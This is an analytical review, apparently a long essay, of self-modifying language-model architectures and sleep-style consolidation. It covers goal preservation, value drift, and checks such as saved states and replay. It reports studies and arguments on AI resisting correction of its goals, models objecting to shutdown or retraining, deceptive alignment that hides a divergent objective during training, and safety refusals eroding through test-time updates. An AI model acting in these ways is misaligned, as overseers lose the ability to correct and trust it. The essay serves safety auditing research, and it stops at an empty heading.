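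After distillation alone, the researchers found, the student had the teacher's knowledge but hadn't learned to use it well. They therefore added imitation. The student sees the beginning of a text that the teacher generated, continues it, and receives

reward = g × (same meaning) + (1 − g) × (1 − edits / length)

The first bracket is 1 if a separate, frozen reward model classifies the two continuations as having the same meaning, and 0 otherwise. The number of edits is the minimum number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one continuation into the other, and the length is that of the longer one. The second part drops to zero if there are too many edits. With g = 0.5, a ten-token continuation that differs in two tokens but has the same meaning gets a reward of 0.9. If only one token differs but it reverses the meaning, the reward is 0.45.

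Neither score compares the student with an external correct answer. If the faster block has learned a false claim, the student scores best by repeating it. HOPE's self-generated targets have the same weakness, although here the teacher stays fixed during each consolidation. The scores also penalize every difference from the teacher, whether it comes from forgetting or from something useful in the faster block's latest update. Consolidation could therefore partly cancel new learning, a possibility the paper doesn't discuss.

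### Dreaming

In the second part of sleep, the model writes synthetic texts, or dreams, that should help it improve. This step builds on SEAL, in which a language model learns to write its own training material. The model receives a context, such as a passage of facts, and generates several texts from it. While it writes, each router also picks an expert at random, which mixes in unrelated knowledge and may reveal connections it would otherwise miss.

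The method ranks the texts by the gradients they would produce. It keeps the highest-ranked texts and a few random ones for variety, then fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each. If a copy does better on the task than it did before fine-tuning, the text that trained it gets a reward of 1. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write similar texts.

Dreaming changes how the model learns as well as what it knows, because the model gets better at producing its own training data. The reward formula and selection procedure stay fixed.

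The paper's abstract describes this as improvement "without human supervision", which is true of the texts, but someone still has to supply a task and a measure of success. For factual knowledge, the researchers used SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions that people wrote.

### Tests of forgetting

In several experiments, the researchers used only consolidation. They again converted the two Llama-3 models and repeated the classification and translation tasks from the Nested Learning paper. The model with consolidation had the highest accuracy on all three classification datasets. The baselines included HOPE without distillation, so this comparison is evidence that the sleep phase itself helps. However, the paper shows the results only as a chart.

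The translation results are harder to interpret. When models learned Manchu and Kalamang one after the other, three stages of consolidation nearly restored the scores from learning each language separately. IT之家's *告别知识截止日* (2026), a Chinese news report on Google's announcement, describes the performance loss as close to zero. But Behrouz and colleagues had already reported the same pattern with three added memory levels and no sleep phase. The new experiment lacks that baseline, though it adds comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning and the Cartridges method, which both did worse than in-context learning on at least one of the languages.

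The same problem affects the BABILong test, in which HOPE remained accurate on texts of up to 10 million tokens. The Nested Learning paper attributes this mainly to the slower blocks, while *Language Models Need Sleep* attributes it to consolidation and self-improvement. Checking either explanation would require a version of the model without sleep.

### New facts and puzzles

The clearest evidence for dreaming comes from SQuAD. The models learned from either one passage or 200, then answered questions without access to the text. The 200-passage test had 974 questions, and the model generated five dreams for each passage.

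| Method | One passage (%) | 200 passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the passages | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep, two memory levels | 48.1 | 44.3 |
| Sleep, four memory levels | 48.9 | 46.2 |
| Sleep without random experts | 48.0 | 44.7 |
| Sleep without gradient-based selection | 47.1 | 45.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |

Without dreaming, accuracy fell by 13.2 points with one passage and 10 points with 200. Most of the improvement over the original model therefore comes from training on texts the model writes itself, which SEAL also does. In the larger test, the sleep framework beat SEAL by 3 points, or about 29 questions. All the models got more than half the questions wrong.

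The researchers also tested sleep on ARC, a collection of visual puzzles in which a model must infer a rule from a few examples. They used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with 11 puzzles for training and 8 for testing, after removing puzzles the model couldn't solve under standard settings. Sleep succeeded 80 percent of the time and SEAL 72.5 percent. With five dreams for each of the eight test puzzles, those rates amount to 32 and 29 successes out of 40, a difference too small to show that sleep is better than SEAL. In-context learning never succeeded, and fine-tuning on synthetic examples without learned dreaming succeeded 10 percent of the time.

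### Mathematical reasoning

Another experiment applied consolidation to competition mathematics. The scores below are the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, over 16 attempts. GRPO is a common reinforcement learning method. OPSD is a form of self-distillation in which the teacher is the same model with a verified solution in its input.

| Test | Original model | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO | OPSD | Sleep (consolidation only) |
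|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.8 | 75.5 | 76.4 | 76.6 | 79.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 68.1 | 66.4 | 68.1 | 67.4 | 69.0 |
| HMMT 2025 | 42.4 | 43.7 | 44.9 | 45.1 | 46.1 |

Sleep came first on every test, including with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, where it led OPSD by 0.2 to 1.6 points. The differences are small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the largest lead over OPSD overall, 2.6 points, is less than one problem per attempt. The paper gives no margins of error.

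Removing imitation lowered the larger model's average score on the three tests by 1.5 points, removing the added expert lowered it by 1.1, and removing the judgement of meaning lowered it by 0.6. Adding an expert to OPSD raised its average by 1 point, which suggests that the extra capacity helps with more than one training method.

Supervised fine-tuning was four times as efficient as sleep for the same number of steps, but it took 3.6 to 4.8 times as long to reach the same scores.

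### What lasts after sleep

Information consolidated into the slower blocks can outlast the text it came from. One of the paper's diagrams shows blocks with chunks of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 tokens. Suppose the fastest block learns a name from the first 1,000 tokens. Before that block updates again at token 2,000, sleep can copy the name into an expert in the middle block. At token 5,000, another consolidation can pass the name to the slowest block, and the middle block's added experts then reset.

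The paper doesn't describe where the slowest block could pass its contents, so its experts would have to accumulate. In practice, the researchers suggest including spare experts from the start and keeping them switched off until needed, which limits growth. Their experiments added five small blocks of width 64. The paper doesn't explain what a model should do once all its spare experts are in use.

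The paper also leaves unclear which changes from dreaming persist. The formulas describe add-on weights in the temporary copies but don't specify which blocks reinforcement learning changes in the running model. The paper doesn't specify whether all users would share one set of changing weights. If they did, one person's text could affect another's answers.

Other researchers use "sleep" and "dreaming" for different methods. In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, Lee (2026) describes a sleep phase that rewrites only fast weights before the model clears its stored context, and reports that longer sleep helped most on problems requiring deeper reasoning. In Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), "dreaming" helps an AI agent organize its memory and correct mistakes.

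### Inspection, rollback and safety tests

An engineer could inspect the model during sleep, because input has stopped and the old and new versions exist side by side during consolidation. The engineer could give both versions the same test questions and keep the old one if the new one did worse. The training texts are also readable, unlike the targets in HOPE, which are lists of numbers.

The paper includes no such check, and the procedure applies the update once training of the new expert ends. Dreaming does test each temporary copy, but only on the task at hand, so a text can earn the full reward even if training on it damages some other ability.

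The paper doesn't mention saving checkpoints or undoing a sleep either. Switching off the newest expert would remove only part of the change, since the faster block has also received new weights and lost its old experts. Later sleeps make the change harder to undo by passing information on to other blocks. A complete rollback would need a saved copy of the whole model, and restoring it would erase everything learned since. With chunks of 1,000 tokens, the model would sleep 1,000 times per million tokens, far too often for a person to review each change.

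The researchers report no tests of safety behavior before and after sleep, such as whether the model still refuses harmful requests or admits uncertainty. A 2026 study they cite, by Kim and colleagues, is a reason to test the latter. It found that self-distillation can suppress a model's expressions of uncertainty while it reasons, and that accuracy on unfamiliar problems fell by up to 40 percent. The researchers argue that consolidating knowledge before dreaming reduces the risk of losing earlier abilities, but they measured only task performance.

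Distillation might also help preserve safety training. The same review mentions a method that uses it to transfer safety behavior from widely used languages to less common ones. In the sleep framework, though, the scores compare the teacher and student only on texts that the two versions generate. If few of those texts contain harmful requests, the student could stop refusing such requests with almost no effect on its score.

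## Does stacking learners threaten reflective stability?

The sleep framework's experiments tested a model's knowledge after consolidation, but not whether its goals had stayed the same. Most of the theory of reflective stability concerns agents that consider a change before making it, so it isn't clear that the theory applies to HOPE and similar networks, which change their weights by formula as they process input.

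### Why an agent might protect its goals

An agent can judge a change to its goal only by the goal it has now. Suppose a chess program could turn itself into a stamp collector. The stamp collector would win fewer games, so a program that aims to win would refuse the change. It would accept faster code, because that would help it win more games.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argues that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions, and whatever they use to measure utility, from modification. He calls this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers counteract it.

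Omohundro also acknowledges exceptions. One could arise when an agent's goal affects how other agents treat it. An agent vulnerable to blackmail might gain by giving itself an overwhelming aversion to paying, provided it could convince blackmailers that the change was real.

### Three ways to value a self-change

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out which agents the argument covers. With each action in their model, the agent does something in the world and also chooses the utility function or policy it will have at the next step.

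One of their examples is a chess agent that finds a bug in its text interface. It can type a command instead of a move and replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. Suppose good play earns an average of 0.5 per move, and after the switch the agent would play carelessly and earn only 0.1 by the original function. If each move counts 10 percent less than the one before, then over an endless future a constant utility of 1 adds up to 10, good play to 5 and careless play to 1.

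| Agent | Utility function it judges by | Policy it expects to follow | Value of staying the same | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Either | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The present one | The future one | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent switches because it uses the new utility function to score what happens afterwards. At worst, it then acts only to survive and keep receiving its constant reward. The ignorant agent is indifferent because its predictions leave out how a new utility function would change the way it plays, and it may damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions according to the original utility function.

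An agent therefore has to predict the effects of changing itself and judge them by its current goals. The Gödel machine has to do both because of its proof requirement. The theorem doesn't cover tampering with the input to the utility function, so a realistic chess agent might still alter the chessboard program to report wins that never happened.

Keeping a goal can also be harmful. If the designers made a mistake in the original utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they intended the function to improve as the agent learned about human values, the agent may turn itself into one that no longer learns.

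### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

A realistic agent that modifies itself has to predict what its new version will do, which is difficult if that version is at least as capable. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals. They call these tiling agents because the design repeats, like tiles on a floor.

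Suppose an agent acts only after proving from its axioms that the action is good, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't list all the successor's future actions, because the successor is meant to work those out itself. So it needs a general proof that whatever the successor proves from those axioms is true.

Löb's theorem rules this out. It states that if a system of axioms proves "if P is provable, then P is true", the system also proves P. A system that proved this implication for every statement would prove it for the false statement 0 = 1, and would therefore prove 0 = 1. So a consistent system can prove the implication only for statements it already proves. It may be able to prove that a weaker system's proofs can be trusted, but then each successor would have to reason from weaker axioms than its predecessor. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle.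 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid it, but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

The obstacle depends on strict proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that it doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. The paper sketches tiling theorems for probabilistic agents that choose the action they would have wanted to commit to in advance. Under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

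The assumptions are strong. The environment must reward agents for what they do, regardless of how they compute it. In the most developed theorem, a self-change can alter the agent's response to only one possible observation and can't force further self-changes. The agent must also estimate the value of its own future choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

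They also expect more realistic theorems to keep some limits on self-modification. An agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change to itself is, because it never observes all the consequences in finite time. The success-story algorithm deals with this by retesting surviving changes at every check.

### Whether the theory covers HOPE

A HOPE model may not modify itself at all under Everitt and colleagues' definition. They note that standard learning algorithms such as Q-learning don't change the agent's policy in the relevant sense. The agent responds differently as it learns, but it follows one unchanging policy that maps its whole history to an action. Similarly, a HOPE model that starts from fixed initial states computes its outputs from everything it has read by a procedure that never changes. Asking whether it keeps its objective then means asking whether that procedure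 works as intended on long inputs.

The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise for HOPE either, because HOPE proves nothing about its next state. But HOPE also lacks the protection the theory describes. In the update equations that Peng and colleagues restate for VisionHOPE, each memory computes an error and applies the result. No step compares the new memory with the old one and keeps the better one.

Outer training comes closest to the judgement of a realistic agent because it can trace the effect of the initial states through all the self-changes that follow, and it scores the outcome by a single objective. However, it does this only for the training sequences, so it does not evaluate self-changes made after training.

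The goal-preservation argument could still apply to a language model built on HOPE if the model reasons in words about a proposed change to itself, as an ordinary language model can. Whether it would then defend its goals depends on what it has learned, and can't be determined from the update formula.

### The regress of levels

When one learner changes another, the slower level normally provides the standard for the faster one. In HOPE, outer training provides the standard for the memories, and people choose its objective. Making a level adaptive raises the question of how to judge its changes. An engineer can add a still slower level to provide a standard, but however many levels there are, the slowest either stays fixed or changes without a standard from a slower level.

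In the experiment by Metz and colleagues, ten learned optimizers trained one another instead of being stacked, with no optimizer above them. But a fixed selection procedure outside the group still evaluated the members and decided which to copy.

The regress is less worrying when all the levels minimize the same objective. In Chandra and colleagues' stacks, every optimizer served to reduce the model's training error, so adding one introduced no new objective. The blocks of the continuum memory system also share one objective. HOPE's self-modifying memories differ because each produces its own target from weights that are changing. The number of levels therefore matters less than whether a level can change the standard by which it or another level learns.

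A fixed slowest level doesn't guarantee good supervision either, because it usually receives only the total or average error. If a model's prediction error is 2 on every token and a self-change raises it to 6 on one token in a hundred, the average rises only to 2.04. If those rare tokens are the ones where the model should refuse a dangerous request, a serious failure would barely change the average.

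Behrouz and colleagues advocate models without separate training and test phases. In such a model, the level that used to stop changing at release would keep changing. Something else, such as a fixed test or a person, would then have to evaluate it.

### Drift without a decision

The theoretical agents risk choosing a bad change. HOPE is more likely to fail by drifting gradually without anyone noticing, because it applies thousands of small updates without evaluating any of them.

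HOPE's optimizer, Delta Gradient Descent, does penalize change. Peng and colleagues show that its basic update, before the retention factor, chooses the new memory W that minimizes

½|Wk − u|² + |W − W_old|² / (2λ)

where k is the key, u is the value to be written and λ controls how much change the update allows. The second term keeps W close to W_old, the memory's state just before the update, but not to its initial state. Suppose 1,000 updates each move one weight by 0.001 in the same direction. The squared changes add up to only 0.001, but the weight ends up a distance of 1 from where it started. The retention factor doesn't bring it back, because it pulls the memory towards zero. For the same reason, VisionHOPE's proof that its memories stay bounded doesn't show that they stay near the initial state.

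A system can instead penalize its distance from an earlier version that people have tested. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, describes continual alignment as satisfying current preferences while staying close to behavior that passed earlier checks. It adds that the target changes with laws, norms and known failures. A model that never drifted from its original objective could therefore become out of date.

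Outer training can select initial states that lead to little drift, but only for the lengths and kinds of text it covers. According to Hubinger and colleagues, a learned objective may lead to different behavior when a system runs longer, or has access to more memories, than it did in training. The 2022 self-referential weight matrix became much less accurate on sequences longer than those in outer training. It lost accuracy rather than a goal, but outer training had no more opportunity to protect a goal at those lengths than to protect accuracy.

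### Why resets and simple memories reduce the risk

Resets limit drift directly. In VisionHOPE, no change outlasts a single image. If every fast weight in a language model reset after each document, the model would start the next one in the state its developers had tested. They could also test it on the longest documents they planned to allow.

This protection weakens if contexts are very long or some changes persist. HOPE's reported results extend to texts of 10 million tokens, over which the model could drift a long way before a reset. The sleep framework is designed to keep some changes after the text ends, and a full reset would erase them.

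Another reply is that a squared-error memory need not contain a goal, since its objective covers only what it returns for a key. This is a good reason not to describe each memory as an agent with its own aims.

Keeping each memory's objective fixed doesn't rule out a change in what the whole model pursues. How a model responds to a harmful request depends on many weights, none of which has to represent a goal. If updates change enough of them, the model may start to comply, even though every memory still minimizes the same squared error.

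### An outer loop can reveal a new incentive

Stacking can also change behavior when the measure of success stays the same. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that could do better either by solving their task or by making future tasks easier. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks more accurately by learning what its users like or by making their tastes more predictable. They call an incentive hidden if the learner wouldn't learn to act on it more often than chance, however much training it had.

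In one test, a learner predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best honest prediction for each was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one number removed all the variation from the other at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, honest predictions give an expected total squared error of 2 per step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the error on one number and removes 1 from the error on the other, which lowers the total to about 1.25. Ordinary gradient descent didn't find this strategy, because each update was based only on the current error.

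Another test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner played against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always increases the immediate reward by 0.5 but lowers the next reward by 1. The inner learner was set up to maximize only the immediate reward, so it should have defected. Cooperation would show that it was sacrificing immediate reward to influence its future situation.

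Without an outer loop, the basic learners in both tests almost always behaved as intended. Krueger and colleagues then kept the same measure of success but added population-based training, which repeatedly replaced the worst 20 percent of learners with copies of the best and varied their step sizes. With large populations, the learners often began to influence their own future tasks, and more frequent copying made this more likely.

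Evaluating results over several steps may explain some of the cooperation, because it lets the outer loop select learners that give up reward now for more later. A different outer optimizer produced cooperation only when it added up rewards over more than one step. But population-based training produced cooperation even when it evaluated a single step. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so its current reward tends to be higher and the outer loop copies it.

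This behavior can also occur without an outer loop. In three of five runs, Q-learning alone kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time, apparently because of the same link between past and present moves.

The researchers also simulated a news service in which each recommendation changed users' interests and their loyalty to the service. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Some drift was built into the simulation, so the experiment showed only that an outer loop could increase it. When learners of equal accuracy were compared, the outer loop increased drift only among those that were right more than 60 percent of the time.

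To fix this, the researchers rotated learners among copies of the environment, so that each learner's influence benefited its successor instead of itself. This nearly eliminated the problem in the two simple tests, except in some cases with small populations and very frequent copying. It didn't work well in the news simulation.

HOPE's outer training also evaluates the effects of many faster updates over a long sequence. In Google's language-modelling experiments, however, the training text was fixed in advance, so the model's predictions couldn't make later words easier to predict. If outer training used live conversations instead, the model's replies would influence what users wrote next. In the sleep framework's dreaming phase, where a model writes its own training data, the threat to reflective stability depends largely on whether the model can also influence the task that determines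 its reward.

### Objectives that training may produce

Krueger's learners changed their behavior without necessarily representing a new goal. According to the mesa-optimization argument, a trained model could go further and search for actions that serve an objective nobody wrote. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish this from meta-optimization, in which engineers try to produce a good optimizer, as HOPE's designers did with its inner updates.

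An unplanned optimizer could still develop in the same model. The closest work that Hubinger and colleagues cite, from before 2019, used reinforcement learning to train networks until they could adapt to new tasks without further weight changes. These networks reportedly learned a reinforcement learning procedure of their own. Outer training would have more ways to produce such a procedure in a self-modifying network, but this doesn't show that the procedure would have a different objective.

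The greatest concern is deceptive alignment, in which a model whose objective differs from the training objective performs well in training so that its own objective won't be changed. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that memory lasting from one episode to the next could help such a model, since it could build on its earlier reasoning faster than training corrected its objective. Further updates might not help either, because an update in response to a detected mistake could improve the model's planning enough to prevent more detectable mistakes while leaving its objective unchanged. They describe this analysis as speculative. The published experiments on HOPE don't test for such behavior.

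### Do current models defend their goals?

Some recent studies test parts of the argument on ordinary language models. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained versions of five open models to describe themselves as their weights, their running process, their model family, their goal or their preferences. They trained each version on 1,200 short dialogues, which they filtered to remove any statement of a desire or intention.

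They then described a maintainer who planned to end one of these things while keeping the rest. Every version objected more often than the original model when the plan would end what it identified with. The increase was 45 percentage points for the version that identified with its weights, 52 for the running process, 27 for the family, 24 for preferences and only 8 for the goal. Most versions became more willing to accept changes to the other things.

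A model trained to identify with its goal was also much more likely to put that goal first when choosing what to carry over to a new deployment. It approved 95 percent of proposals to shut it down and hand its work to an identical system, compared with 47 percent for the original models. This fits Omohundro's reasoning, since the goal would survive the shutdown. Models given control over a successor tended to build that successor as their own continuation if they identified with something shareable, such as weights or a goal.

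The results suggest that what a model protects depends partly on how training describes its "self". They come from choices in written scenarios, and none of the models was rewriting its weights. Training a HOPE model to identify with its weights could be awkward, because under the definition used in that training, changing the parameter values creates a different individual, and a HOPE model changes some of its weights after every chunk.

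### Evidence on value drift

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. In each of 54 runs, a model started with an empty prompt, drafted and tested new versions, and could stop when it found no further benefit. The two Claude models always stopped on their own, but GPT-4o did so in only 11 percent of its runs. Stroganov extended one of GPT-4o's other runs to 101 versions.

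Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in the prompts of all six models and remained through long runs, although the wording kept changing. This is some evidence that stated values can survive many rounds of self-revision. However, Stroganov measured what the prompts contained, not how the models behaved. Each model's weights also stayed fixed while it wrote and judged each version of its prompt, so they could have supplied the same values every time. A network that rewrites its slower weights might not have this fixed source of values.

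Fixed weights don't guarantee stable behavior either. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested a coding agent that stored strategies from earlier tasks as text and read them before new ones. The weights of its language model, the largest in the Qwen3 coding series, didn't change. After the agent accumulated memories, its refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45 percent, and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. In a customer-service scenario, a particular incident could suddenly change the agent's behavior.

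Safety training can also be fragile when a model's weights change during use, according to *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026), which studied deliberate attacks on several open models.

Gradual drift may be harder to catch than an attack because no single step looks abnormal. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites simulations in which an agent's behavior diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions. The survey treats that number as a rough estimate, since real inputs may vary much more or less than the simulated ones.

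Drift is also hard to measure because a language model's answers vary from run to run, so some apparent drift is only noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test that first measures this noise and then checks its sensitivity on models with known amounts of drift. The researchers made these models by fine-tuning two models on medical advice and varying the share that was subtly harmful from none to all. The resulting change was concentrated in particular tendencies, and a single overall score would have missed it.

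### What the experiments on self-referential networks leave unmeasured

The experiments on the 2022 self-referential weight matrix, HOPE and VisionHOPE measured accuracy, prediction error, game scores and memory. None measured whether a network kept a value or safety-related behavior as its changes to itself accumulated. The language models that Google trained from scratch learned to predict text, and the HOPE paper reports no safety training that the updates could have eroded. VisionHOPE only had to recognize what was in an image.

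The effect of self-modification on drift is also unknown. The HOPE paper compared fixed and adaptive key and value projections, but only on perplexity and accuracy. A direct test would give both versions the same safety training and the same long text, then ask them the same questions at several points in the text. Asking again after a reset would show whether the original behavior returns. Repeating the test on texts longer than those in outer training would show whether any stability extends beyond the lengths for which training selected it.

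## Which levels keep a fixed objective, and what an auditor can check

The experiments on HOPE and its relatives didn't track a network's values through long use, so an auditor would have to look for changes directly. This is easiest if the network has an auditable objective, which is one that is written down outside the weights, that the system can't change, and that an auditor can check each update against. People wrote down the outer objective in all seven designs discussed so far. The designs differ more in their faster levels, which can keep learning after outer training ends.

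### The seven designs compared

| Design | Outer objective | Inner loss | Source of inner targets | Step size comes from | Time of updates | Initial state | What persists after use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 network | Squared error on supplied answers | None | None; the network outputs each change | The network | Every time step | Outer training | Nothing after the sequence |
| 2022 matrix | Task error or reward | Squared error | The matrix itself | The matrix | Every input | Outer training | Nothing after the sequence |
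| Stacked optimizers | Model's training error | The same error | Training data | The next optimizer, or people for the outermost one | Every training step | Step sizes chosen by people | The trained weights |
| Continuum memory system | Next-word error | The same error | The text | Engineers | End of each block's chunk | Outer training | Depends on the variant |
| HOPE's self-modifying memory | Next-word error | Squared error | Each memory's own weights | A memory | End of each chunk | Outer training | Nothing after a reset |
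| VisionHOPE | Error on image tasks | Squared error | Each memory's own weights | A memory, within limits | End of each row or column | Outer training | Nothing after the image |
| Sleep framework | Next-word error | Difference from the old version, plus rewards | The old version, texts the model writes, a task score | Engineers | Before each block's update | The trained model | Updated blocks and added experts |

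The row for stacked optimizers covers Chandra and colleagues' stacks but not learned optimizers. Behrouz and colleagues place a learned optimizer's weights on the slowest level because only outer training changes them. An auditor could test a finished learned optimizer once and expect it to stay the same.

Training on the outer objective normally ends when a network is released. After that, the inner loss, its targets and the step size determine the updates. Only the stacked optimizers and the continuum memory system take all their inner targets from outside the network.

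### A fixed formula with changing targets

An objective ranks possible weights from better to worse. The squared-error formula can't rank them without a target, so the source of the target matters as much as the formula.

Suppose two copies of a one-weight memory, with weights of 2 and −2, receive the same key, 1, and the same value, 3. With an external target of 3 and a step size of 0.1, the delta rule moves the weights to 2.1 and −1.5, so both get closer to 3. If each copy instead generates its own target by multiplying the value by its weight, the targets are 6 and −6, and the weights move to 2.4 and −2.4. The weights move apart even though both copies use the same formula, key and value.

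An auditor who has the current weights can calculate these targets, but can't use them to detect that the weights have gone wrong, because the targets come from those same weights. If an earlier update had mistakenly turned 2 into −2, the next update would reinforce the mistake. The 2022 matrix has the same property, and Irie and colleagues describe its training patterns and learning rates as "self-invented".

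HOPE's continuum memory system keeps a fixed objective. If the text continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", the target is "Paris" whatever the weights are, so an auditor can measure the error on a chunk before and after an update and see whether it fell. The self-modifying memory generates its own targets, so a fall in the inner loss shows only that a memory's response to the key has moved closer to its own response to the value.

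The slower blocks have a fixed objective, but the self-modifying memory still affects their updates because it supplies their input. If the memory changes, the blocks receive different numbers for the same sentence and compute different gradients, even though the target word is the same.

The sleep framework falls between the two. The old version of the model serves as a fixed standard during each consolidation, and the updated model then becomes the standard for the next. If each sleep preserved 99.9 percent of some behavior and nothing restored the rest, about 37 percent would remain after 1,000 sleeps. An auditor could avoid this moving standard by keeping one early version and comparing every later version with it.

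### What the inner loss reveals

Even with external targets, an auditor may learn little about what a memory does from the formula for its inner loss. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, studied layers that, during use, update a small network to match keys with values. They trained new models with each inner update reversed, which made the match worse. In another version, they read from the memory with the key instead of the query.

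| Version | Language model perplexity (lower is better) | Quality of generated views, in decibels | Image classification accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal updates | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34 |
| Reversed updates | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61 |
| Key in place of query | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18 |

Neither change made much difference. For the reversed updates, this is easy to explain when the inner loss rewards a large dot product, as in the language model. A normal update adds vkᵀ to the memory and a reversed one subtracts it. Outer training can compensate by producing −v instead of v, so the memory and the network's output stay the same as with normal updates, even though the written objective has the opposite sign.

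Liu and colleagues also gave already trained models more inner steps per update. The inner loss fell, but results on language and image generation got worse. An auditor therefore can't treat a low inner loss as a sign that the network is working well.

This evidence applies only partly to HOPE, because HOPE uses a squared error. With a step size of b and a key of length one, a reversed delta rule would multiply the old content at that key by 1 + b instead of 1 − b, so repeated writes would make the memory grow. Outer training couldn't fix that by changing the sign of the value. The study also excludes methods whose inner updates reduce the final task error, so it isn't evidence against the continuum memory system's next-word objective.

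### What next-word prediction leaves open

The next-word objective is fixed and written down, but it scores only predictions of the words in the text. Many sets of weights can predict a text equally well but respond differently to a request that isn't in it.

*Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* includes a simple test of this problem. Before answering each of 50 harmful requests, a model took up to ten steps of next-word training on the request itself, with no harmful answers in the training data. The researchers counted the requests that led to at least one harmful response in ten attempts. The share of such requests rose from 2 to as much as 24 percent for a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters, and from 2 to 38 percent for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion. It changed much less for larger models. For Llama-3 with 70 billion parameters, it went from 4 to at most 8 percent,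 and for Qwen3 with 32 billion, it never rose above the original 2 percent.

More training didn't always have a larger effect. The smaller Llama-3 model went from 2 percent to zero after one step and then to 24 percent after two. Each of the 50 requests counts for 2 percentage points, so small differences mean little. But an auditor who knew only the objective and the text couldn't have predicted which models would become less safe.

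The fixed objective still helps trace a change to its cause. An auditor can calculate how much each document contributed to an update and check whether the update improved predictions as intended. To find out what else changed, the auditor has to test the model's behavior.

### Five possible checks

The update equations allow several checks, although experiments support only some of them.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses | Main cost | Basis |
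|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save states at chunk boundaries | When a change began | What the change does | Storage | Equations |
| Replay a logged input | Altered weights or missing inputs | Harmful updates that followed the rule | A second run and a stored log | Equations |
| Measure distance from the initial state | Unusually large changes | Small changes with large effects | A copy of the initial state | Equations, and related experiments on fine-tuned models |
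| Freeze or reset one level | Which level a behavior depends on | Behavior that several levels can produce | One or more test runs per level | Experiments on fast-weight models |
| Repeat safety tests | Changed answers to the test questions | Untested behavior | A test run on a copy | Experiments after a few updates, not long use |

### Saving states

The storage needed depends on how many weights change. *Constant-Memory Recall* (Larson, 2026) describes a small DeltaNet variant with 14.0 million trainable parameters. Only its two memories change during use, and each is a 64-by-64 matrix. Together they hold 8,192 four-byte numbers, or 32,768 bytes.

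An auditor who saved both memories every 64 tokens would have 15,625 copies after a million tokens, totaling 512 megabytes. Saving every 10,000 tokens would take only 3.3 megabytes. The text log needs about 4 megabytes at four bytes per token. The trained weights take another 56 megabytes and the model's fixed tables about 26, but these are stored only once.

A continuum memory system with large blocks would be much harder to record. If a billion two-byte weights changed, one copy would take 2 gigabytes. Saving a copy after every 512-token chunk would take about 3.9 terabytes per million tokens. An auditor would have to save states less often and use the log to reconstruct the ones in between.

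A saved state also has to include everything that affects later updates, including the last few tokens, which HOPE's convolutions use, and the gradients that the slower blocks accumulate until their chunks end. These accumulated gradients can take as much space as the blocks themselves. Saving when all the blocks finish a chunk together, at token 8,192 in the earlier example, avoids having to store them.

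### Replaying the input

The equations determine every later state from the initial state, the program and the complete input, so an auditor who has all three should be able to reproduce the weights by running the same input again. A mismatch would suggest that someone had altered the weights, that the input log was incomplete or that the program had changed.

The auditor needs to allow for small rounding differences, since processors may add numbers in a different order during the replay. In a self-modifying memory, these differences can grow because the changed weights produce the next update. Comparing the replay with saved states at regular intervals would keep the differences from accumulating over the whole log. The sleep framework also makes random choices, including which experts help write each dream, so its log would also have to include the random numbers or the texts the model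 generated.

An auditor can also use a replay to test the effect of one input. The auditor removes a suspicious document from the log, runs the remaining text and compares the two final models. Any difference comes from that document, including its influence on later updates. The test requires rerunning the model on everything after the document and storing users' text, which may be private.

A successful replay proves only that the updates followed the rule. If a harmful document changed the model according to that rule, the replay will reproduce the damage exactly.

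### Distance and direction

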